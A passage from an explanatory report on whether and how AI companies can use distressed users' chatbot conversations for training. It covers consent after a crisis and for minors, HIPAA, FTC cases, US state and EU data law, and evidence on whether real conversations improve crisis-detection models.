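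Many people might not mind being contacted. For *An Emergency Department Survey on Research Participation*, Skoblenick, Hsu and Swainson (2023) approached 51 patients in a Canadian emergency department who had attempted suicide or were thinking about it, and 50 answered. Of these, 84% were interested in a hypothetical trial of the drug ketamine, and 96% in a follow-up a week later. The survey measured willingness rather than capacity to consent, and the trial offered a possible treatment, which a request for data does not.

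It is hard to know how long to wait after a crisis before asking for consent. Nugent and colleagues note that suicidal thoughts come and go and that suicide risk is highest in the weeks after a person leaves a psychiatric hospital, so a few quiet days don't mean the crisis is over. The company also has to avoid sending a notification that reveals the conversation to someone else who sees the phone. It could leave a neutral message inside the app with no deadline, and treat silence as a refusal.

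Asking people to donate old transcripts would leave the developer with less data. The Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, says this process can be slow and expensive, and that the people eager to share may not be typical. Users who died could not reply, so the collection would lean toward those who recovered. A model might then learn least about the people in most danger. That is a real drawback, but it does not entitle a company to take the conversations without permission.

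Companies can also ask for consent again after a set time or before a new kind of use. Pendse and colleagues favor treating consent as a continuing dialogue but recognize that repeated requests could discourage people from seeking support. They suggest that boards of people with experience of mental illness advise on how often to ask. The right to withdraw matters under every option, and it would be most useful if companies waited for a period before training on a conversation.

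For an adult like Maya, asking for consent after the crisis seems the best of these options. If she refused in advance, that refusal should still be binding. If she agreed in advance, she should have to confirm it once she is well enough to think about it.

### Children and teenagers

Research with minors normally needs a parent's permission and, when the child is old enough, the child's own agreement, called assent. This lets the parent judge risks the child may miss and gives the child a say in how her words are used.

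Asking a parent for consent to train on a crisis conversation can itself do harm. If the parents of a 15-year-old are asked about her conversation about suicide, they learn that it took place, and if she was writing about abuse, the abuser may find out. Many young people keep such things to themselves. *Exploring the Views of Young People* (Dekel, Marchant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,765 people aged 16 to 24 in the UK, 82% of whom had harmed themselves. About 40% of those who had self-harmed had not sought help from any source on the survey's list, which included friends and family.

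Letting the teenager decide alone is not obviously better. She may be able to understand the question, and *Assessing children’s competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* describes a version of the MacCAT-CR adapted to assess children's competence. But at 15 she would be giving a company permission that she might regret at 25, when it could no longer remove her words from its models.

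Fear of upsetting teenagers is a weaker reason not to ask them. *Identifying Ethical Issues in Mental Health Research with Minors Adolescents* cites a randomized trial of suicide screening in which students who answered questions about suicide were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts than those who did not. Blades and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts fell nearly twice as much in adolescents as in adults.

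One solution is to require permission from both a parent and the teenager, at different times. The parent would agree in general terms when the account is opened, and the teenager would decide about a particular conversation after the crisis, without the company telling the parent that the conversation exists. A refusal from either would be final. For younger children, who may not understand what training is, leaving crisis conversations out altogether would be simpler.

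### What people with experience of distress accept

People's willingness to share health data depends on who receives it. In one German survey, *Health data sharing in Germany*, 43% of people would share theirs with public research institutions, while 66% would not share it with technology companies. In another, *Sharing health data for research purposes*, 91% would let German universities use their data, but only 30% would let pharmaceutical companies do so. Willingness to share with research institutions may be higher in the second survey because the data would be anonymized.

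People who have been through a crisis are not generally hostile to research. In the survey by Dekel and colleagues, 68% strongly agreed that mental health data should be used to understand mental illness, and people who had harmed themselves gave broadly similar answers to everyone else. But 77% strongly agreed that they should have the right to opt out. This gives only limited support to a company's opt-out rule, because the question was about using mental health data for research, and respondents were warier about their own social media posts. Asked about research on those posts, 39% were negative and another 33% would accept it only on certain conditions. Some considered their posts more personal than their medical records. A conversation with a chatbot during a crisis is probably closer to a private post than to a hospital record, although the survey dates from 2019 and 2020 and did not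 ask about chatbots.

The most detailed recent statement is *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research* (Jones, Barber and colleagues, 2026), in which a British advisory group of people with personal or family experience of mental illness sets out guidelines for companies that want to use health service records without patients' explicit consent. The group did not reject commercial research, but it would weigh the risks and benefits of each application, with patients and the public involved, and keep individual records inside secure systems that the health service controls.

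But it firmly opposed letting companies see free text, such as clinicians' notes, unless patients have agreed. Those notes summarize what a patient said, while a chatbot's log contains the person's own words, which the company already has.

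## What does health data law require of AI companies?

US law protects Maya's message mainly according to who holds it, so in most of the United States, a therapist's office and a chatbot company would have very different duties if she sent them the same sentence. In the European Union, both would hold health data, because protection there depends mainly on what the message reveals about her.

### Who has to follow HIPAA

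HIPAA's privacy rule binds covered entities, which are health insurers, billing clearinghouses and health care providers who send claims electronically. It also binds their business associates, the companies that handle patient information for them. HHS's *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021) explains that the rule protects most identifiable health information that either group holds or transmits, in any form.

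HIPAA covers what Talkspace clients write to their therapists, because Talkspace provides treatment through licensed therapists and bills insurers. When a user tells ChatGPT that she wants to die, OpenAI is not treating her or billing an insurer, so HIPAA does not apply, even though the message is about her health.

HIPAA can cover a company's work on one product but not another. If a hospital runs its patients' messages through ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI becomes the hospital's business associate and may use the messages only as HIPAA and its contract with the hospital allow. But if a patient downloads her hospital record and pastes it into an ordinary chat, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but doesn't protect the one she pasted.

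A covered entity generally needs a patient's written authorization to use identifiable messages for anything beyond treatment, payment and "health care operations". Operations include improving the quality of the entity's own care, so a clinic might not need authorization to train software to spot suicidal messages from its own patients. Training a chatbot for sale to the public would be much harder to fit into that category.

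### Two ways to take a record out of HIPAA

Talkspace can avoid needing authorization by de-identifying its records. HIPAA lets a covered entity do this without asking patients, and it no longer applies to the records once they are de-identified. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two methods.

Under the first, called safe harbor, the organization removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, street addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and all dates except the year. According to a summary on JD Supra, it must also remove identifiers of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and must not actually know that what remains could identify the patient. So the name of the firm that let Maya go would have to be removed, but her account of losing the job and the sentence about her family managing better without her could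 stay.

The last of the 18 items is a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as "current President of State University". Identifiers must be removed even from the middle of a paragraph, which is hard to do in a therapy transcript because people don't label the identifying parts of what they say.

The second method is expert determination, in which a person with statistical training examines the data, concludes that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents the analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Escaping HIPAA* (2012) explains that the expert may consider contracts that restrict what recipients do with the data, and that this method lets an organization keep more dates and places. An AI developer would probably prefer this method, since a conversation that runs over months makes little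 sense without those details. HHS acknowledges that some risk of identification remains under both methods.

Once a record passes either test, HIPAA does not limit what anyone uses it for. A clinic could use de-identified conversations to study suicide, build a therapy chatbot or train customer service software. Talkspace can therefore build Tee from its clients' records without their authorization if the de-identification is sound.

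### Are therapy messages psychotherapy notes?

HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes. The regulation, as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, defines these as a mental health professional's notes "documenting or analyzing the contents of conversation" in a counseling session, kept separate from the rest of the patient's record. Most disclosures of them need the patient's authorization. Notes lose this status if the therapist files them with the rest of the record, according to Psychiatric News' *Remember to Keep Psychotherapy Notes Separate From Patient’s Medical Record* (2016).

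A client's texts to a therapist probably don't qualify as psychotherapy notes, because the definition covers a professional's notes about a conversation, and the texts are the conversation itself. The platform also stores the texts automatically in its own system, whereas a therapist sets psychotherapy notes apart. So if a Talkspace therapist privately wrote "client feels like a burden to her family", that note could have more protection than the client's message saying so.

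The rule lets a clinic use psychotherapy notes without authorization for its own training programs, but it describes them as ones where students, trainees or practitioners learn under supervision, and a language model is none of these.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal regulator for companies outside HIPAA, and it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its two best-known cases about online mental health care involved advertising.

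BetterHelp, an online therapy company, told people who filled in its intake questionnaire that their answers would stay private. The FTC alleged in 2023 that the company then gave Facebook, Snapchat and other platforms email addresses, IP addresses and some questionnaire information to target ads at similar people. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million for refunds and to stop sharing health data for advertising. In 2024, Cerebral, which offers psychiatric care online, agreed to pay more than $7 million to settle FTC charges that it had exposed the data of nearly 3.2 million people to platforms such as LinkedIn and TikTok through tracking software. Cerebral also had to delete most data it did not need for treatment, payment or operations, unless patients agreed to let it keep the data.

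Both companies sent information to outsiders after promising confidentiality. An AI company that trains its own model on its own logs doesn't share them with outsiders, and if its terms disclose the training, it hasn't broken a promise. In February 2024 the FTC warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly rewrote its terms to allow AI training on data it already had. Anthropic changed its default openly in 2025, showing every user a pop-up, though a regulator might still object that the switch was already set to "on".

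A second tool is the Health Breach Notification Rule, which applies to companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA. They must tell users and the FTC about a breach, and a 2024 revision clarified that a company's own unauthorized disclosure counts as one. A personal health record must be able to draw on several sources and exist mainly for the individual's benefit. ChatGPT Health seems to fit this definition because it connects to medical records and step counters, but an ordinary chat in which someone mentions suicide fits much less well. In-house training would also be hard to treat as a breach, unless the model later repeated a user's words to a stranger.

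In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, to explain, among other things, how they use personal information from conversations. The FTC was conducting a study and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

### Deleting the model

A company that only pays a fine can keep the model it built, so the FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models trained on wrongly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Everalbum, a photo storage app, had used its customers' pictures to develop face recognition and had kept pictures from closed accounts. In 2021 it agreed to delete the pictures and the models. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and to delete data from Kurbo, its diet app for children as young as eight, along with any models built with that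 data. Kurbo had collected the children's information without proper parental permission.

This remedy would fill the gap that Crisis Text Line left when it asked Loris to delete the data but did not mention models.

It is uncertain how far the remedy of deleting models would apply to a large chatbot. Everalbum and WW both settled, so no judge had to decide how much tainted data justifies destroying a model, and both had fairly narrow products. A safety classifier built entirely on improperly taken crisis conversations would be an obvious candidate for deletion. A general chatbot might have learned from the same conversations among billions of other documents and would cost vastly more to replace, so a regulator might well accept a promise to leave them out of the next version. The classifier would then receive the harsher penalty, even though it is less likely to repeat anyone's words.

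### States that look at the content

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is the clearest American exception to the rule that protection depends on who holds the data. It applies to nearly any business that handles the health data of people in Washington, except for data that HIPAA already governs. It protects information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health. This includes conclusions a company draws from other data, explicitly including those drawn by machine learning.

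A business may process such data only with consent for a specified purpose, or as far as necessary to provide something the person asked for. The company doesn't need to train next year's model on Maya's message to provide the chat, so if she lived in Seattle, it would seem to need her consent for that training. Accepting general terms does not count as consent, and neither does agreement obtained through deceptive design. Individuals can sue companies that violate these rules.

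The Act does not require users to connect a health app to be protected, so the law matches the broader reading of Anthropic's health data policy, which also covers users who haven't connected one. A company could still try to rely on the exemption for de-identified data. It would have to make sure nobody could reasonably link the text to Maya, commit publicly not to re-identify it, and bind recipients to the same promise.

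About 20 states have general privacy laws, many of which require consent for sensitive data, but they define sensitive data differently. Virginia's law covers a mental health "diagnosis", and a user's message saying "I want to die" is not one. Colorado's also covers a "condition", which is easier to apply to someone who has never seen a doctor.

Utah took another approach in 2025 with HB 452, a law on mental health chatbots. It covers chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that a reasonable person would believe offer it. Suppliers may not use people's messages to target advertisements, sell them, or share them with third parties. There are a few exceptions to the limits on selling and sharing, such as for contractors that keep the product running. The law would have prohibited a Utah therapy chatbot from doing what BetterHelp did. But it doesn't forbid suppliers from training their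 own models on the same messages, and it may not cover people who confide in a general-purpose assistant.

### Children's data

The federal children's privacy rule, COPPA, requires a parent's permission before an online service collects personal information from a child under 13. It applies if the service is aimed at children or its operator knows that a particular user is under 13. When the FTC revised the rule in 2025, it explained that giving a child's information to third parties to train AI is not integral to a service, so a company needs a parent's separate permission to do this. The revised rule also forbids keeping children's data indefinitely. Amazon had already paid $25 million in 2023, partly for keeping recordings of children talking to its Alexa assistant, and had to stop improving its algorithms with data it should have deleted.

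The rule does not cover a 15-year-old, and the separate permission concerns disclosure to other companies. If an 11-year-old lies about her age to use a general chatbot and writes about abuse, the company may not know that the rule applies to her.

### When a safety duty requires more watching

Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills across 34 states in late August 2026. Bills that limit data use often forbid companies to share minors' chat logs for advertising or to collect more data than the requested service needs. The tracker has a separate category for restrictions on training data, but the laws that passed have not focused on training. *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), an April survey by the law firm Orrick, describes no limit on training with users' chats. The closest laws it mentions are California laws on disclosing where training data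 came from.

Several of the new laws require companies to look for distress. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for suicidal users, measure suicidal thinking with "evidence-based methods" and report each year how many crisis referrals they made. New York and Oregon also require detection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out that, to comply, a company may have to monitor conversations, keep logs and draw sensitive conclusions about users, which may conflict with users' wishes and the company's duties under privacy law.

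The conflict is partly avoidable. A classifier can scan a message, trigger a helpline banner and add one to a tally without anyone storing the text, and California's annual report must contain no personal information about users. But a company that has to show its methods are evidence-based will want examples to test them on, and one that users can sue, as they can in California and Oregon, will want a record of what its chatbot told them. These are reasons to keep conversations for a limited time. Neither requires using them for general training, though little in these laws appears to stop a company from doing so once it has stored them.

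### A federal bill on chat logs

The US measure that addresses training most directly is a draft bill, the House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), dated 9 July 2026 and sponsored by Representative Valerie Foushee. It would forbid chatbot companies to train on the logs of anyone they know, or should know, to be under 18. Training on adults' logs would require affirmative consent, requested in a separate notice in plain language, and accepting general terms would not count. Refusing would have to be as prominent an option as agreeing and take no more steps. Companies could keep logs for no more than five years, with narrow exceptions.

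These provisions would change much of what the main companies do now. A thumbs-up could no longer override an opt-out, because it isn't an answer to a specific request. A company could not give worse service to people who refuse training, so Google would probably have to let Gemini users keep their chat history without agreeing to training. The clause on training also makes no exception for conversations that a system has flagged for safety, so it would protect swindlers as well as Maya. People could sue for their actual losses or up to $10,000 per violation.

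The bill is a long way from becoming law. The copy on the Consumer Federation of America's website has blanks for the bill number and committee. Gluck and Fryc's tracker, which includes federal bills that have passed a committee, did not list it in late August.

### How European law treats the same words

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any company that offers its services to people in the EU, wherever it is based. Three of its requirements affect AI training.

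One is purpose limitation, which means a company must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use it for incompatible ones. To judge compatibility, the company must consider the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which the person shared the data, how sensitive it is and how the new use could affect that person. Maya wrote privately about suicide because she wanted a reply. Most of those factors count against training on her message, though a company would answer that it named model improvement as a purpose from the start.

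The company also needs a legal basis. AI developers usually rely on "legitimate interest", which does not require consent. The company must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the person's rights and reasonable expectations.

The most important additional requirement for distressed users is Article 9, which prohibits processing health data, including data about mental health, unless a listed exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. One exception allows processing to protect the vital interests of a person who is unable to consent, which might justify an emergency intervention but not training months later. Another covers data that a person has manifestly made public, which excludes private chats. The exceptions for medical care and research have conditions that a commercial chatbot would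 have trouble meeting. Companies therefore usually need explicit consent to train on this data.

The EU's Court of Justice has read "health data" broadly enough that Maya's messages may qualify even though she never names a diagnosis. In 2022 it held that data from which someone could deduce a person's sexual orientation has the same protection as a direct statement of it. In 2024 it ruled that an online pharmacy's orders for medicines are health data even when no prescription is needed and the buyer might be shopping for someone else. By that reasoning, "I want to die" almost certainly counts. Her first message, about her family managing better without her, is less clear, but the argument for including it is stronger once a classifier has flagged it as a sign of suicidal thinking.

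In a 2023 case about Meta, the court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole batch. Applied strictly to the billions of messages in a training set, that rule would make most chatbot training unlawful. National courts have hesitated to go that far. In May 2025, a higher regional court in Cologne refused, in urgent proceedings, to stop Meta from training on public posts, and rejected the argument that stray sensitive data in them was an obstacle. Training on private chats is harder for a company to defend, because users did not choose to publish them.

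Article 9 can hinder efforts to help distressed users, as well as the use of their data for training. When Facebook introduced software to detect suicidal posts in 2017, it excluded the European Union.

### What European regulators have decided

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued Opinion 28/2024 on AI models. Under the opinion, a developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if it can show that the chance of extracting someone's data from the model, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of text would not meet that test on its own.

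The board accepted that legitimate interest can support AI training if a company passes all three steps. It also confirmed that regulators can order a company that trained unlawfully to erase the data set or even the model, a remedy similar to the FTC's. But it said little about Article 9 or the compatibility of purposes, which are the two hardest issues for crisis conversations.

Italy's regulator has taken the strongest action against individual companies. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for having no valid legal basis, an inadequate privacy policy and no working age check. The regulator opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model, so the fine did not settle whether Luka could train on lonely users'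 conversations with Replika.

The case against OpenAI did concern training. The Italian regulator briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for training the model on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and according to press reports the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The case therefore offers little support for the argument that such training is unlawful.

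### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, will require hospitals and other holders of health data to make it available for certain secondary uses, including training and testing AI. Most of these requirements will apply from March 2029. A company will apply to a public body for a permit and work on the data, with names removed, inside a secure system. It may not try to identify anyone, or use the data for advertising or to make decisions that harm people. Patients can opt out without giving a reason.

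This differs from a chatbot's opt-out because an outside body examines each use. Makers of wellness apps will also have to supply data, so a meditation app with a chat feature might have to share some of its records. General chatbots probably won't have to, because they were not built for health. But OpenAI could apply for a permit like anyone else, and might then learn about suicidal crises from clinical records under much tighter controls than those on its own logs.

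### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed loosening the GDPR for AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The package has two parts on separate timetables. The part that amends the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, following a provisional deal on 7 May that Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes. The part that amends the GDPR is still a proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position only on 21 October 2026.

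The Commission's draft of Article 88c would treat developing and operating AI as a legitimate interest. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger (2026) explain in *Digital Omnibus Package* that this would settle only the first of the three steps in the legitimate-interest test. A company would still have to show that training on distressed users' conversations is necessary, and weigh those users' interests. The Commission also proposed an unconditional right to object to this use of personal data.

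The Council first opposed the article. In April, Agence Europe reported in a headline that the Council had "definitively" closed the door on it, but by October the article was back, renumbered 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Estonia had objected to singling out AI for special treatment, while Germany had pressed for looser rules, including an exemption from the GDPR for some businesses.

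In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically outweigh people's rights. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads the text as still requiring the two to be weighed against each other, because that weighing is part of the legal basis the new article refers to. That reading seems better, but noyb is right that most of the safeguards the Council cites already exist. One of them, the right to object, is also weaker than what the Commission had offered, because people must give reasons that relate to their own situation and a company can sometimes refuse. To keep her conversation out of training, Maya might have to explain to the company why it was so sensitive.

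The second provision, Article 9(2)(k), would create a new exception for sensitive data in AI training. Kaufmann and Eisenmenger found the Commission's version unclear about whether the exception would let a company deliberately train on health data. The Council of the EU's February draft, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), closed that possibility by stating that the exception does not apply where the sensitive data is necessary for the purpose. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026), the Council also wanted companies to check regularly that their safeguards work and to document the results. In the October text, as KIberblick describes it, health data may be in a training set only incidentally. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

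A developer training a suicide classifier would need crisis conversations for that purpose, so it could not use the exception in the Council's text and would normally need explicit consent. A developer doing general training could use the exception for distress it had failed to notice. But once its safety system flagged a conversation, it would have found health data and would have to remove it. Anthropic's terms let a safety flag override a user's refusal to allow training, whereas under the Council's text the same flag would be a reason to remove the conversation from training. The Council's rule could encourage companies to look less carefully for distress, though the duty to take effective measures to avoid such data should discourage this.

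The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about how far to change the GDPR, and in October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating with the Council until it does.

### One message under both systems

Suppose Maya wrote "I want to die" to a general chatbot that trains on chats by default, and she never changed her settings. The table compares what the company could do with her message in a US state with no health data law of its own, in Washington State, in the EU now, and in the EU under the Council's proposal.

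| Use | Most permissive US states | Washington | EU now | EU under the Council's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying to her | Allowed | Allowed, because she asked for it | Allowed with a valid exception, such as explicit consent | Same |
| General training | Allowed if the terms disclose it | Needs separate consent | Probably needs explicit consent | Allowed only if the message is there incidentally; the company must delete it once found |
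| Training a suicide classifier | Allowed if the terms disclose it | Probably needs separate consent | Probably needs explicit consent | Same |
| Training on a flagged chat after she refuses | Allowed if the terms reserve the right | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Deleting a model trained unlawfully | Possible through the FTC | Possible through the FTC | Possible by a regulator's order | Possible, though companies could argue that rebuilding is disproportionate |

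If she had written to a Talkspace therapist instead, HIPAA would protect her message in every US state until Talkspace de-identified it. The company could then train on it without her consent. In Europe, removing her name would help the company much less, because coded text remains personal data if the company can still link it to her.

Her earlier message, about her family managing better without her, contains no diagnosis, so it isn't health data under a law like Virginia's. But in Washington and the EU, it can become health data as soon as the company's software infers that she may be suicidal.

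European law gives users much stronger rights than they seem to have in practice. OpenAI trains on Europeans' chats unless they opt out, as it does with Americans' chats. If "I want to die" is health data, training on chats by default is lawful only if OpenAI filters out such messages or can rely on another exception, and it has not disclosed which it does.

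## Does learning from real conversations make models safer for people in distress?

A company that trains on Maya's conversation can say it does so to protect the next person in her situation. This defense assumes that models become safer by learning from real conversations, because these contain indirect, gradual and unusual signs of danger that invented examples miss. Real conversations do contain such signs, but how much the conversations help depends on whether the company uses them to measure failures, build tests, train a safety classifier or improve the chatbot itself. There is very little evidence about the last of these uses.

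### What invented examples miss

*SuiChat-CN* (2026), a test of how well AI models judge suicide risk in Chinese group chats, relies on a list of words and phrases that can signal danger. Many are slang, abbreviations or euphemisms. These were difficult to list by hand, so the project used a language model to search for them in real chats. The finished list has 3,508 entries, of which 1,366 are indirect signs.

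Conversations written by AI models also differ from real ones in what people talk about. According to *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), synthetic conversations contain too many clinical details, such as how severe someone's depression is, and too few facts about the person's life. They are also less emotionally volatile. Maya's opening was nearly all about her life, so a classifier trained only on synthetic conversations might miss her distress because she never mentioned a symptom.

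In *EMPATH*, Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 2,478 real Crisis Text Line conversations about grief with conversations written by three AI models. All the real texters identified as Black. Distress fell overall in both sets, but real texters in a negative state moved to a positive one in their next message 14.9% of the time, compared with 10.3% for synthetic texters, whose distress tended to last longer or lift more abruptly. The real conversations also followed more varied paths. In one example, a real volunteer told a bereaved parent about an online community for people with similar losses, while a synthetic volunteer offered only a general helpline and the emergency room. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) likewise concludes that synthetic counselling dialogues do not reproduce the dynamics of human ones.

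A developer that knows to test long conversations can still use invented ones to find dangers that develop gradually, without reading anyone's messages. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, after many messages, offer an answer that broke its own rules. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) found a similar pattern with simulated users. The chatbots' behavior grew more concerning as conversations went on, sometimes gradually and sometimes right after the first exchange.

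Some signs of distress are too unusual for any training set to include in advance. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, Slingshot AI's mental health chatbot, from users who had opted in to research. One user had explained a private code to Ash, with symbols for self-harm and colors for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier missed it, even though Slingshot had trained that classifier on real usage. Ash recognized the code from the user's earlier explanation and offered crisis resources. This suggests that remembering what a user has said can matter more than having learned from other people's conversations.

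### Using conversations to find failures

OpenAI's October 2025 work on sensitive conversations is often the first evidence people cite for learning from real use. OpenAI describes five steps in which it defines the possible harms, measures them, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and the product, and then measures again. The second step explicitly uses real conversations, along with tests and user research. OpenAI also used real traffic to estimate how much the changes had helped, but it does not say whether it trained the model on any of those conversations.

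The table shows the reported reductions in undesired responses, those that did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines. The clinicians judged responses to difficult conversations.

| Area | Estimated fall in real traffic | Fall according to clinicians | Responses clinicians reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 677 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 630 |
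| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 507 |

The two sets of percentages have different baselines. The traffic estimates compare the update with the August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also reports only relative falls, so a 52% fall could mean that undesired answers went from 40% to 19%, or from 4% to 2%. The exact sizes are uncertain because the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Such disagreement is more likely to obscure a difference between two models than to create one.

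The improvement was probably real, but nobody can tell how much of it came from users' conversations. While clinicians were supplying answers and ratings, OpenAI also rerouted sensitive conversations to safer models, expanded access to hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. The company may have used real conversations only to find where the model was failing, then trained it entirely on what the clinicians supplied.

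In May 2026 OpenAI reported further gains in handling danger that becomes clear only over time, as when earlier signs of distress may change the meaning of a request that looks ordinary. In tests with single long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests where the risk emerged across separate conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI had changed both the model's training and the context it received, through the safety summaries described earlier, so these results don't isolate the effect of user data either. OpenAI itself used imitations to measure gradual danger, with test conversations "designed to emulate high-risk situations".

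Anthropic's results show that real conversations can make testing more informative. Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of clearly risky single messages that Anthropic had made up, but in only 36% of real conversations that users had sent through the feedback button. Part of the gap arises because recovering from an older model's poor replies is harder than starting afresh. Opus 4.1 had also dropped to 56% on a separate test with longer exchanges. Even so, the harder test revealed a weakness that the single-message test had missed, and Anthropic could find it without training on the conversations. Two newer models, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 91% and 73%.

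The audit of Ash also supports checking real use. Stamatis and colleagues repeated four published safety tests, and every model scored near 100% on two of them, so those two could no longer distinguish the models. In the real conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 cases of suicidal thoughts or self-harm that the safety classifier had missed. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three, all about self-harm, were specific failures that the company could examine. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot, and outsiders cannot check the findings because the transcripts are private. But the audit used only conversations that people had agreed to share for research.

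### What crisis services gained

Crisis services have trained safety classifiers on real messages for about a decade. Crisis Text Line's first triage software looked for 50 words, such as "die" and "cut", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. It wrongly flagged "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed "I am walking towards the bridge".

The charity then trained a model on the opening messages of texters whom counsellors had later rated as high-risk. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) reports that, on more than 45,000 new conversations, the model had 52% fewer false alarms and a 13% lower miss rate than the word list. That was a large improvement over human guesswork, but a list of 50 words is a weak baseline by today's standards. A current language model would probably detect the danger in the message about the bridge without any special training.

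Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later version, which drew on an archive of 65 million messages and enabled the charity to answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. This use of other people's conversations has a concrete benefit for someone in immediate danger.

Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, trained a crisis detector on only 721 messages that patients had sent to their clinicians at Cerebral, an online psychiatry company that later settled with the FTC over patients' data. About a third of the messages were real crises. They then ran the detector on 102,471 messages sent in October 2022. It caught 97.5% of the crises, and about two-thirds of its flags were right. Crisis specialists typically saw an urgent message within about ten minutes, whereas responses had previously taken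 more than nine hours on average.

Much of that time saving probably came from having an alert system at all. The researchers did not test a detector trained on invented messages, which might have saved nearly as much time. A company can also ask for consent more easily when it needs 721 training messages rather than millions.

Newer studies have tried to make finer distinctions. *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,309 chats with suicidal people on Sahar, an Israeli crisis service. In 312 of them, volunteers and their supervisors had judged the danger imminent and brought in the police or a child protection bureau. A model that counted phrases from a prepared list found 49% of those chats, and 47% of its flags were correct. Language about being a burden, like Maya's remark about her family,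 was associated with a slightly lower likelihood of imminent danger. Such language may help identify people who are suicidal without helping much to predict whether they will act tonight. Models that process whole sentences might do better.

Other researchers are studying helpline records in languages and age groups that earlier work neglected. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* uses chats from people aged 14 to 25 who contacted a German helpline. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its researchers believe is the first such classifier for calls in Levantine Arabic. Its accuracy varied substantially with the model and the definition of risk. Most research on detecting suicide risk uses social media posts or clinical notes, whereas in a helpline call a trained operator assesses the danger while the person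 is still talking.

Conversations can also help services train people. Nguyen, Olson and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting from Downturns*, used more than 1.5 million de-identified Crisis Text Line conversations to study how volunteers learn. Among volunteers with long careers, 36% did not improve. A service could offer them extra help if it spotted them early, but that is still difficult. Even when the researchers compared volunteers' early conversations with their later ones, their best method correctly told improvers from non-improvers only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

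### Why most flags are wrong

As the earlier example showed, false alarms far outnumber correct flags when only 500 messages in a million show suicidal signs. How much a developer can change that ratio depends on which errors the classifier makes. Suppose the classifier starts with 95% sensitivity (another name for recall) and 99% specificity, meaning it correctly ignores 99% of messages without such signs.

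In general, if *p* is the share of messages that show the signs, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, then

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The table applies this to the same million messages and shows what happens when a developer improves one part of the classifier.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Messages with signs found | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
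|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 475 | 9,995 | 4.5% |
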